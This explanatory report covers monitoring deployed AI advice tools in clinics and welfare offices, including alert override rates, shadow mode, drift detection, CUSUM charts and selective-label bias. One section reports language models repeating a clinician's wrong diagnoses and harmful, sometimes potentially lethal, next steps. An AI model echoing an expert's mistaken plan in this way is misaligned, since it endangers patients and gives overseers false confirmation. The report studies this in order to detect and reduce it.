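Penda tracks clinicians' responses day to day with its *left in red* rate, the share of visits in which AI Consult's last check was red in at least one category, such as diagnosis or treatment. When a clinician changes the plan after a red alert, the tool checks it again and will probably return yellow or green if the change fixed the problem.

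Korom and colleagues suggest that a high rate may mean clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or decided not to act on them. Only the last of these is an override. The rate alone does not show which of these happened, but a fuller record can help. A missing display time points to a technical fault, a pop-up dismissed within half a second was probably not read, and a coded reason suggests a deliberate choice.

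Interpreting the rate requires a comparison group. For clinicians who did not have the tool, Penda ran AI Consult in *shadow mode*, where the software logged its output without showing it to them. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so the alerts were apparently changing very little. After Penda made the tool more reliable and began coaching clinicians, the rate fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

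Shadow mode also showed that some red alerts clear even when clinicians never see them. Among clinicians who saw no alerts, the first check was red in at least one category in 45% to 50% of visits, but only about 40% of visits ended in red. Clinicians had probably dealt with some of the problems as they completed their notes. Without this comparison, Penda could have mistaken these ordinary corrections for responses to the tool.

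Part of the improvement came from a drop in the share of visits whose first alert was red, which fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool. Korom and colleagues think clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red alert.

The last colour is associated with the quality of diagnosis, history-taking and examination, as well as treatment. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the last diagnosis check was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For history and examination, the figures were 33%, 23% and 15%.

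In visits with at least one red alert for the diagnosis, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, twice the reduction across all visits. This suggests that acting on alerts produced much of the benefit. However, the comparison is not quite fair because the tool changed which visits received a red alert, so those visits may have involved different kinds of patients or clinicians in the two groups.

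The rate is much less suitable as a measure of a clinician's judgement, because the AI is grading the response to its own advice. A clinician who correctly rejects a bad alert will usually leave the visit in red, and would have avoided this by following the alert. Physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits where the diagnosis was left in red.

By the end of the study, the clinician at the tenth percentile had a "left in red" rate of 0%, down from 20%. That could reflect excellent care or automatic obedience to the tool. If about 4% of red alerts are unsafe, as in the later trial, a clinician who receives 100 should refuse about four, though some of those might still turn green once the clinician explains the reason in the notes. If clinicians clear every alert for months, it would be sensible to read a few of their records to check that they are not following the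 tool automatically.

### Miscalculated scores at a child-welfare hotline

One of the best studies of how experts respond to wrong advice comes from social work and predates the current language models. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool for the call screeners who decide whether the county should investigate reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. The tool used county records to predict risks such as the child's later removal from home, and showed the screener a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the default was to investigate, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

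After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so screeners had seen some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the score each screener saw with the score the tool should have shown, then looked at what the screener decided.

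Screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score that misestimated risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could draw on the caller's account and the family's file, which probably made some wrong scores look implausible.

This is encouraging, but the study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the correctly calculated score, which can itself be wrong about a family. The result therefore shows that screeners partly compensated for a software fault, but not how well they would recognise mistakes built into the model.

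Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of the county's screening decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Following the tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. The findings on accuracy were less clear. Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) and found that organisational pressure also affected how much they relied on the tool. A manager who pushed for a higher acceptance rate might have removed some of the overrides that narrowed the disparity.

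The 2020 study was possible only because the researchers could recover both the displayed score and the correct one. An office that stores only the corrected data after repairing a fault cannot learn how its experts responded to the wrong advice. Doctors or lawyers might not do as well with a language model, because its wrong answers may come with plausible explanations, whereas a score of 19 for an apparently minor call looks odd.

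### When the AI repeats the expert's view

Agreement between an expert and an AI is reassuring only if the AI reached its answer independently. Many tools take the expert's notes as input, so they may repeat the expert's opinion in more confident language.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 difficult published cases, using 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's lists and an instruction to do its own analysis.

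When the models were given an expert clinician's lists of diagnoses and next steps, their own lists became more like the clinician's. The share of runs in which the model and the clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three next steps in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models also included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, but some of that gain was probably copying, because the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis.

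Lopez and colleagues then gave the models lists that omitted the correct diagnosis and proposed some harmful next steps. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with a high reasoning setting did not drop at all. Of the proposed steps that could have led to a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of 20 runs and 30% in more than half the runs.

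AI Consult uses GPT-4o to look for errors in a clinician's notes rather than to list diagnoses, so the effect on its alerts could be much smaller. Most of the evidence also comes from simulated exchanges about unusually hard cases. The models studied date from 2025 or earlier, and an institution should test the one it uses.

The clinics show signs of a similar problem. In their review of the first version of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians had fully adopted 25 of its 115 harmful recommendations and partly adopted 42. They concluded that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. When the team re-examined the 37 recommendations that reviewers had called major safety concerns, many turned out to be judgement calls, and most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The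 percentages therefore may not mean that clinicians preferred bad advice.

A clinician can follow that kind of advice by leaving the note as it is, but following beneficial advice meant changing the note enough to remove at least part of a risk. Much of the difference between 58% and 22% may therefore come from how much effort each response took. Red alerts flag something in the notes as a problem, so following one normally requires a change, and in the trial clinicians followed safe alerts more often than unsafe ones.

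An invented example shows how echoing misleads anyone who relies on agreement. Experts are right in 80% of yes-or-no cases before they see any advice, and they use one of two tools:

| | Independent tool | Echoing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with experts who are right | 90% | 98% |
| Agrees with experts who are wrong | 20% | 70% |
| Overall agreement | 76% | 92% |
| AI error rate | 12% | 16% |
| Experts who are right, when the tool agrees | 95% | 85% |

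The echoing tool is wrong more often, but it would almost certainly have the higher acceptance rate, because people rarely reject their own opinion. Its agreement is also much weaker evidence that the expert is right, raising the chance from 80% to only 85%, compared with 95% when the independent tool agrees.

An institution can use stored records to check whether a model echoes experts' answers, with no extra work for the experts. It runs the model again on a few hundred inputs, with and without the expert's proposed answer, and counts how often the advice moves towards that answer. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary even when the input is the same. If a tool's job is to check the expert's plan, the plan can't be left out. Reviewers can instead put a plausible wrong diagnosis into copies of sound notes and count how many still receive a green tick.

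If the test finds a strong effect, the institution can have the AI give its own answer before it sees the expert's. Changing the prompt may also help. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident, the misleading lists no longer made GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash less accurate. Either way, the institution should record whether the AI had seen the expert's first judgement, so that analysts can report those cases separately when they measure reliance.

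## Detecting changes over time and differences between groups

An error rate measured in March may no longer hold in September. By then, a hospital may be seeing more children, the vendor may have updated the model, or someone may have edited the prompt. Experts' habits also change, for example when they stop reading warnings that have usually been right. The average error rate can also stay steady while the tool gets worse for one group of patients or clients.

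Dolin and colleagues divide changes in the data into three types. In *covariate shift*, the cases change but the right answer to any given case does not, as when a clinic's patients get older. In *label shift*, some answers become more common, as flu diagnoses do in winter. In *concept drift*, the right answer to the same case changes, for example because of a new dosing guideline. This can be very hard to notice because the tool receives the same inputs and gives the same advice as before.

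### Signals that need no reference judgement

Software can track many measures every day without expert review, such as the mix of cases, the share of missing inputs, the share of red alerts, and how often experts edit drafts. These measures can reveal small changes because they use every record. If a tool returns 5,000 responses a week and 10% are normally red, chance will rarely move the weekly share by more than a percentage point, so a jump to 14% would be obvious immediately.

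Such a jump would show that something had changed, but not that the advice had become worse. Each signal has both harmless and worrying explanations:

| Signal | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More red alerts | An outbreak has brought in sicker patients | A new prompt causes false alarms |
| Fewer edits to drafts | The drafts have improved | Experts have stopped checking them |
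| More missing inputs | A new clinic doesn't offer one of the tests | A data feed has failed |
| No change | The tool works as well as before | A new guideline has made its advice wrong |

Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model to decide which patients with chronic illnesses nurses should contact first. In mid-2023, its monitoring software detected a shift in the results of one blood test, and Noori and colleagues report that the cause was a new testing kit introduced that March. Clalit then ran the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the kit would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. The shift barely affected the predictions, but a similar shift in a more important input could have affected them much more.

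Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests for a change in the data and for a fall in performance. The performance test checks whether accuracy has dropped by more than a margin chosen in advance. A margin is useful for the other signals too, because large samples make trivial changes statistically significant. With 100,000 responses a month, a rise in red alerts from 10.0% to 10.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it probably doesn't matter.

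Testing for a fall in performance requires reference judgements. Random audits should continue even when every automatic signal is steady, because an institution that audits records only after a signal changes would miss the outdated guideline in the last row of the table.

The scoring can also change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which a new instruction to the model judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0% on the same notes. Rescoring a fixed set of old records will reveal a change in the judge, and rerunning the tool on old inputs will reveal a change in the tool. If neither result has changed but experts find more errors in new records, the cases or the data feeds have probably changed. Reviewing new records is still necessary, because a fixed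 set contains only the kinds of cases the institution had when it chose the set.

### Patterns in the MedLog pilots

Some faults appear only when an analyst sorts the records by time or by the age of the data. In the Bern intensive care unit, patients who later developed organ failure had about as many alarms in the first hour after admission as those who stayed stable. The alarms from that hour, 16.5% of the total, were therefore of little use in identifying the patients in danger.

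BEACON also gave false reassurance when a patient had no recent test for lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when circulation is poor. Noori and colleagues found that, in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about, so the model had apparently learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign of good health. An earlier evaluation found only a minor effect, but it excluded times when lactate measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

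The alarms may also have changed the model's inputs. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of about 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. If the alarms prompted some of these tests, changing the alarm threshold could later change the laboratory data.

In the Ho Chi Minh City pilot, alerts became more common as patients' tetanus worsened but stayed common while they recovered, perhaps because the training data included little from the recovery phase. The model gave a probability of at least 90% in 39.8% of night alerts and 14.6% of day alerts. Comparing one month's night shifts with the next month's day shifts would therefore show a large change even if nothing had drifted. These patterns are tentative because the pilot had only 15 patients.

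In San Diego, the model answered each question about sepsis care seven times, and any two answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant but 86.4% on whether there was an infection. Repeating a question is an easy way to detect uncertainty in a model's answers, but it doesn't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Noori and colleagues saw no sign of data shift over the three months.

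### The cumulative-sum chart

Once reviewers score a random sample every week, the institution needs a rule for deciding when a run of errors is more than chance. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct case. It detects gradual changes well, according to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), and hospitals already use it to monitor surgeons.

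The institution first chooses a baseline error rate and a rate it fears, say 4% and 8%. The score for each reviewed record depends on how much more likely that result is at the feared rate than at the baseline:

error: ln(0.08 / 0.04) = +0.693

correct: ln(0.92 / 0.96) = −0.043

The chart starts at zero. After each review, the institution adds the score to the running total, and if the total falls below zero, it resets it to zero. Here is a short invented run:

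| Reviews | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 correct | −0.22, reset to zero | 0 |
| 1 error | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 correct | −0.43 | 0.26 |
| 2 errors | +1.39 | 1.65 |
| 20 correct | −0.86 | 0.79 |

About 16 correct cases cancel one error, so the total tends to rise when the error rate is above about 6% and fall when it is below. Resetting the total to zero prevents a year with few errors from hiding a later month with many.

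Suppose the institution sets the alarm level at 4 and the error rate doubles to 8%. The average change per review is then:

0.08 × 0.693 − 0.92 × 0.043 ≈ 0.016

At that pace the total takes about 250 reviews to reach 4, or five weeks at 50 reviews a week. The true average is closer to four weeks, because the resets cancel some of the falls. The time to an alarm varies widely by chance.

A lower alarm level detects a real change sooner but causes more false alarms. These are approximate averages for 50 reviews a week:

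| Alarm level | Time to detect a doubling | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| 4 | 4 weeks | 2 years |
| 5 | 5 weeks | 5 years |

Raising the level from 3 to 4 adds more than a year to the time between false alarms but delays detection by about a week. If the tool gives 1,000 recommendations a week, about 40 extra errors occur during that delay. This may be acceptable if the errors are unnecessary blood tests, but not if they are overdoses.

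Rare errors take much longer to detect. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a chart that tracks low Apgar scores, a sign that a newborn is in poor condition. Low scores occurred in 0.6% of births to first-time mothers, and the chart needed an average of 710 births to detect a rise to 0.9%. It gave a false alarm about once every 1,730 births. At 50 reviews a week, 710 reviews would take about 14 weeks.

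Waiting for outcomes delays detection further. In *CGR-CUSUM*, which monitors failures of medical implants, a chart that counted failures within one year of surgery raised its alarms about a year later than charts that used each failure as it happened. A welfare office that charts only appeal rulings cannot detect a change until they arrive, so it should also chart reviewers' verdicts.

If the tool starts receiving harder cases, its error rate may rise even though it handles each kind of case as well as before. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives a version that adjusts for this by using each case's expected risk, *p*. For a chart that watches for a doubling of the odds of an error, the scores are:

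correct: −ln(1 + *p*)

error: ln 2 − ln(1 + *p*)

In an easy case with an expected risk of 2%, an error adds 0.67 to the running total and a correct answer subtracts 0.02. In a hard case with a risk of 20%, an error adds 0.51 and a correct answer subtracts 0.18. Inaccurate risk estimates make the adjustment inaccurate. The adjustment can also hide an important problem, because more patients receive wrong advice when hard cases become more common.

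### Looking at the results every week

Many institutions will prefer to compare the error rate so far with the baseline using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. As with reviews in batches, each repeat of the test raises the overall chance of a false alarm, which reaches about 32% after 50 weekly tests.

One test uses the same scores as the CUSUM but never resets the total to zero. If the true error rate is 4% or lower, the chance that the total *ever* reaches ln 20 (about 3.0) is at most 1 in 20. The institution can therefore check the total after every review and stop at any time without making the test invalid.

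The disadvantage is that earlier good results offset later errors. After a stable year of 2,500 reviews, the total would be around −33, and the test would need most of another year to detect a doubling. The institution can avoid this by starting a new test each quarter, but the 5% limit then applies to each quarter separately. The CUSUM does not carry good results forward in this way, but it will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

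Researchers have retrospectively applied related tests to deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol and to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of his patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using CUSUM charts and sequential tests to track how often clinicians disagree with a model judge. This seems sensible but remains a proposal, and a rise in disagreement could come from a change in the judge, the tool or the cases.

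### Evening appointments in New York

The fourth MedLog pilot monitored a model that predicts whether patients of the Mount Sinai Health System will miss their appointments. The outcome of every appointment became known, so Noori and colleagues could check 2,914,264 predictions without expert reviewers. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. At other times of day, it overestimated the share of missed appointments by 5 to 13 percentage points.

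Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so the gap of 26.8 points changed the overall average by about 0.02 points, too little to notice. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap, because the group contained 2,122 appointments, which gives a margin of error of about two points. The likely cause was a different mix of services, since women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments but only 5.9% of the rest.

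The model was also less accurate in severe weather. Noori and colleagues measured its accuracy by *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who misses an appointment than to one who attends. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.646 on ordinary days and up to 0.084 less during severe weather, when the rate of missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points on average. A drop that lasts only a few days could easily go unnoticed in a monthly average.

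### The difference between men and women in Bern

BEACON was less accurate for women than for men. Its AUROC for predicting circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men, and for respiratory failure it was 0.87 and 0.89. The AUROC for respiratory failure also fell with age, from 0.97 for patients under 50 to 0.82 for those aged 65 or older.

Noori and colleagues used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to track the gap between the sexes over consecutive 18-day periods. For circulatory failure, the gap reached 0.311 in early February 2026. The CUSUM rose to 0.231, just above its warning level of 0.225, and then fell back. Noori and colleagues think the spike probably resulted from small group sizes rather than a lasting change.

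The pilot included 64 women and 148 men, so only about 11 women were newly admitted in each period. Suppose six of the 11 developed circulatory failure and five did not. AUROC would then depend on 30 pairs, each matching a patient who developed failure with one who did not. If the model gave one of the six a very low risk, it would rank five pairs wrongly and AUROC would drop by 0.17. BEACON makes hundreds of predictions per patient, but predictions for the same patient are too similar to make up for the small number of patients.

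The warning level was also uncertain. Noori and colleagues set it at four standard deviations, but they estimated the standard deviation from only the first two periods. If measurements are normally distributed, an estimate from two of them is less than half the true value about 38% of the time, which makes the warning level less than half as high as intended.

The drop back below the warning level doesn't show that the model works equally well for both sexes. The chart measured changes from the gap in the first two periods, so a constant gap would not trigger a warning. An institution should also compare the groups over the whole period. In Bern, the overall gap of 0.06 is worth checking with more patients.

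### Forty comparisons

Suppose a welfare office divides its clients by age, language, disability and local office, and tests 40 groups for a raised error rate at the 5% level. If the tests are independent and no group has a real problem, the office should still expect two false alarms:

40 × 0.05 = 2

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

If it repeats all 40 tests every month on new records, it should expect 24 false alarms a year.

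The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.125% for each group. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round below 5%, but it misses more real problems. With 100 reviews per group and a normal error rate of 4%, the ordinary test raises an alarm at eight errors and the corrected test at 12. If one group's error rate has doubled to 8%, the ordinary test has a 55% chance of detecting the increase, and the corrected test has about a 10% chance.

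An office can also limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of trying to avoid every false alarm. Dolin and colleagues mention versions of this approach for many monitors that run continuously. An office with a small audit budget could also use the ordinary test as a first screen, then review a new random sample from each group it flags. If none of the 40 groups has a real problem, an average of 0.1 groups (40 × 0.05 × 0.05) will fail both tests. The office should choose the groups before it sees the results, because people who search for long enough will usually find a group that looks bad.

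Simulations give mixed evidence on using CUSUM charts to monitor groups. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports quick detection of lasting drops in performance, with few false alarms. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found that false alarms and missed shifts depended much more on which group of simulated patients they generated than on the disease. They conclude that an alarm level tuned on one group of patients may not work for another. Their study is small and uses synthetic data, but the warning is plausible, so an institution should test its alarm levels on its own past records.

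Roy and colleagues also point out that a test may find no difference because the group is too small. A report of no difference should therefore state how large a difference the test could have detected. With 100 reviews and an alarm at eight errors, the welfare office would have about a four in five chance of noticing a rise from 4% to 10%, but would miss a rise to 8% nearly half the time.

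## What the records cannot show, and the comparisons that help

Reviewing more records reduces uncertainty due to chance. But some questions remain unanswered however many records an institution keeps, either because nobody looked for the answer or because the answer depends on what would have happened without the AI.

### Missed problems in unflagged cases

Suppose an AI tool reads 10,000 cases and flags 1,000 of them. Experts investigate every flagged case and a few of the others:

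| | Checked: real problem | Checked: no problem | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (1,000)** | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| **Not flagged (9,000)** | 9 | 441 | 8,550 |

The log contains 309 real problems, and the tool flagged 300 of them, so its *sensitivity*, the share of real problems it flags, seems to be 97%.

If the experts picked the 450 unflagged cases at random, 2% of all unflagged cases probably contain a problem:

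missed problems = 9,000 × 9 / 450 = 180

sensitivity = 300 / (300 + 180) = 62.5%

Nine is a small number, so the 95% interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 47% to 78%. Even its upper end is far below 97%.

The log also makes the tool look worse than it is at leaving problem-free cases unflagged. Of the 1,141 checked cases with no problem, the tool left only 441, or 39%, unflagged. Among all 10,000 cases, it left about 93% of those with no problem unflagged. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes both distortions, which medical researchers call partial verification bias.

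If the experts chose the 450 cases because something looked wrong, the log alone is not enough to determine sensitivity. The 8,550 unchecked cases might contain no problems, in which case 97% is correct. If the experts found problems at least as well as random selection would have, the unchecked cases contain at most about 171 more, and sensitivity is at least 62.5%. It could be lower if they did worse than random selection.

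*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this situation for decision-makers, such as judges, who know things that are not in the records. An analyst can then give only a range for some measures of performance. To give a single estimate, the analyst needs records of every relevant factor that influenced which cases were checked, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being checked.

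*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a common correction, named after Begg and Greenes, that applies the rate of problems among checked cases to unchecked cases with the same test result. The 180 above was calculated this way, so the correction cannot fix an estimate based on cases that experts chose on suspicion. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that such corrections also fail when the checks turn up few missed cases. If experts had checked only 45 unflagged cases at random, the estimated sensitivity would be 100% if they found no problems, 60% if they found one, and 43% if they found two.

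Random checks are practical when a check means reading a file. At 18 minutes each, 450 would take 135 hours. They are much harder to justify when a check could hurt someone. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only if a blood test is above a threshold, so they know little about cancer in men below it. But few ethics committees would approve biopsies on healthy-looking men to evaluate a tool. One alternative is a gentler check, such as following patients over time. In a well-known study of lung scans, 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, and researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. Gentler checks may miss some problems, so the institution should report their results separately. It should also record why each case was checked, so that analysts can separate random checks from those prompted by suspicion.

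The same gap exists in many professions. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, hiring, credit and financial auditing. A bank, for instance, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

### Heart models that failed on untested patients

Selective verification can make a tool look good when it is worse than guessing. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The models learned from emergency patients whose doctors had ordered cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test, to predict who would then need a stent or bypass. They did well among such patients, with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770, where guessing scores 0.5. Among patients who had no heart test, the AUROC for predicting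 a serious cardiac event within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, which means the models tended to rank patients who had such an event below those who did not.

Some heart disease does not show on an ECG. Doctors order an invasive test for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood result. These invented numbers show the effect:

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
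|---|---|---|
| All patients | 20 of 1,000 have the disease (2%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Tested | 18 of 40 (45%) | 140 of 900 (16%) |
| Not tested | 2 of 960 (0.2%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

A model trained only on tested patients will predict higher risk from a normal ECG, which is correct for those patients but badly wrong for everyone else.

The two scores in the study measure different outcomes, which could account for some of the drop. But models trained only on types of heart attack that show on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, so the difference in outcomes probably isn't the main cause. A hospital that wants to use a tool on everyone who arrives with chest pain should therefore evaluate it on a sample drawn from all of those patients.

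### Mistakes that experts and the AI share

If an AI recommends the wrong decision an expert already had in mind, the log records an accepted recommendation and nobody has a reason to complain. Expert reviewers may also miss the error if they learned the same habits.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers planned each patient's care, then revised the plan after feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patient independently. The researchers also offered a blood test for anaemia to adults with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered one.

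About 49 of 449 patients had anaemia. The health workers' original plans included no test for about 45 of them, and after the AI's feedback the number was about 44. The physicians also missed about 45, so an audit that used their decisions as its reference would have accepted nearly all of these omissions. The blood test revealed them because patients received it whether or not anyone suspected anaemia.

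Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for a missing outcome when they may all be wrong in the same way. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a method that learns partly from experts' decisions in cases where they are consistent. One setting it studies is a child-abuse hotline, where outcomes are visible only for the calls that staff decide to investigate. In simulations, the method performed best except when experts shared a bias.

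An institution can look for shared mistakes by giving a cheap, harmless test to a random sample of people, or by asking specialists from elsewhere to review some files. These checks have their own errors, but those errors are less likely to be the same ones.

### Advice that changes the outcome

Good advice can prevent the outcome it predicts, so outcomes can be a misleading reference judgement even though they don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of returning to hospital within a month. Nurses phone all of them and sort out problems with their medicines, and only 20 return. From the log, the model appears to have doubled the true risk, but it may have been exactly right about what would have happened without the calls.

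If the vendor retrains the model on these records, it will learn to predict a 20% risk for such patients. The nurses may then stop phoning them, and 40% will again return.

Bad advice can also look right because people acted on it. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient would not survive intensive care, doctors may withhold that care. When the patient then dies, the prediction appears correct in the records.

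A rise or fall in measured accuracy after launch does not prove benefit or harm, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows. In the setting it studies, a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after launch is no use for deciding on treatment, because the outcomes would have moved away from the predictions if the model had changed treatment in a way that mattered.

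*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) finds that ordinary performance measures such as AUROC are biased unless the analyst adjusts for how likely each patient was to receive treatment. The hospital therefore has to record which patients nurses called as well as which patients returned. The adjustment can still fail if nurses chose whom to call for reasons they did not write down.

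A more direct approach is to deliberately vary the intervention in a limited number of cases and see whether the outcomes change. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes such a procedure, which gives a yes-or-no answer and can be repeated as part of monitoring. Where possible, the institution can also avoid the problem by asking reviewers whether the advice was sound given what was known at the time, since later events cannot change that.

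### Harms that are rare or late

The randomised trial of AI Consult recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths. In the main analysis, 14 patients whose clinicians had the tool died or were hospitalised, compared with 17 whose clinicians did not have it. The 95% interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut these events by more than half or nearly doubled them. The independent review found no event that the tool had caused, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that their data provide little information about rare harms. They estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

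The trial followed patients for 14 days, which is too short for some harms to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. An alert prompted the clinician, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had diagnosed a cold and sent him home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

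A bad clause in a contract may cause no trouble for ten years, and a poor pension recommendation may take even longer to cause harm. Monitoring in these professions therefore has to rely mostly on experts judging the advice itself, with a few cases followed for much longer.

### Comparisons that fill the gaps

An institution's log contains decisions that experts made with the AI available, but not the decisions they would have made without it. Several kinds of comparison can supply some of the missing information:

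| Comparison | What it can show | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of unflagged cases | How many problems the AI misses | Expert time; unnecessary tests |
| Shadow mode | What the AI would have advised, and what experts do without seeing it | The institution may store a warning that nobody acts on |
| Staggered introduction | The tool's effect, separated from changes that happen everywhere | Delay; many sites needed |
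| Random withholding | Decisions and outcomes without advice in current cases | Some people miss useful advice |
| Randomised trial | The average effect on errors or outcomes | Consent, follow-up and large numbers |

### Shadow mode at Penda

In Penda's quality study, AI Consult ran in shadow mode for the 49 clinicians in the comparison group, so Penda could see which colours the tool would have shown in their 18,990 visits.

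Shadow mode, in which the tool's advice is hidden from experts, is the safest way to test a new tool before launch because its mistakes cannot mislead anyone. But it cannot show how experts would respond to the advice, and it becomes ethically awkward when the hidden advice is good.

Korom and colleagues reviewed 12 patient safety reports from the study, five of them from the comparison group. In three of those five, AI Consult had logged red alerts that were hidden from the clinician and might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. One was a missed work-up for anaemia, and another was an unsafe prescription for a newborn. In the third, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died. Several of the red alerts in that case had called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

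Showing the alerts might not have saved the patient, since clinicians with the tool also left many alerts unresolved. Penda could also reasonably argue that the comparison group received the usual care, and that nobody yet knew whether the tool helped. Still, storing a credible warning without telling anyone is harder to defend than never running the tool.

One compromise is to have a senior clinician read the most serious hidden alerts as they arrive and intervene under a rule written in advance. This would make the comparison group's care slightly better than usual and the tool's measured benefit slightly smaller, which seems acceptable if it prevents a death. In the later trial, the researchers switched the tool off for the control group, which avoided the problem but left no record of the alerts the tool would have produced.

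### Staggered introduction and withheld advice

Suppose a city gives an AI tool to six randomly chosen welfare offices in March and to six others in September. By August, the error rate has fallen from 12% to 9% in the first six and from 12% to 10% in the six still waiting, perhaps because the benefit rules became simpler. Someone who looked only at the first six offices before and after March would attribute the whole drop of three percentage points to the tool, even though the rate fell by two points in the offices without it.

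Every office gets the tool eventually, so staff may accept a staggered rollout more readily than a permanent control group. A shortage of trainers often forces a gradual launch anyway. The city has to choose the order at random, because if keen managers go first, their offices may improve for reasons unrelated to the tool. With only 12 offices, ordinary differences between them could hide a small effect.

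The first weeks may also be unrepresentative. During AI Consult's first month, the group with the tool had 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the next seven weeks, after Penda had improved the tool and begun coaching clinicians, the group with the tool had 12.7% fewer.

Once everyone has a tool, an institution can still withhold the tool's advice in a random share of cases. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for risk scores that need regular retraining. The score does not guide care for people in the *holdout set*, so their outcomes show the risk without the score's influence. A larger holdout set makes the updated score more accurate but leaves more people without the score's help. The paper gives methods for choosing the size and demonstrates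 them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

Withholding AI advice in some cases works better for measuring its effect on common errors than on rare outcomes. If an institution withholds advice in 500 of 10,000 cases and 2% of cases turn out badly, it will see about ten bad outcomes without the AI, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

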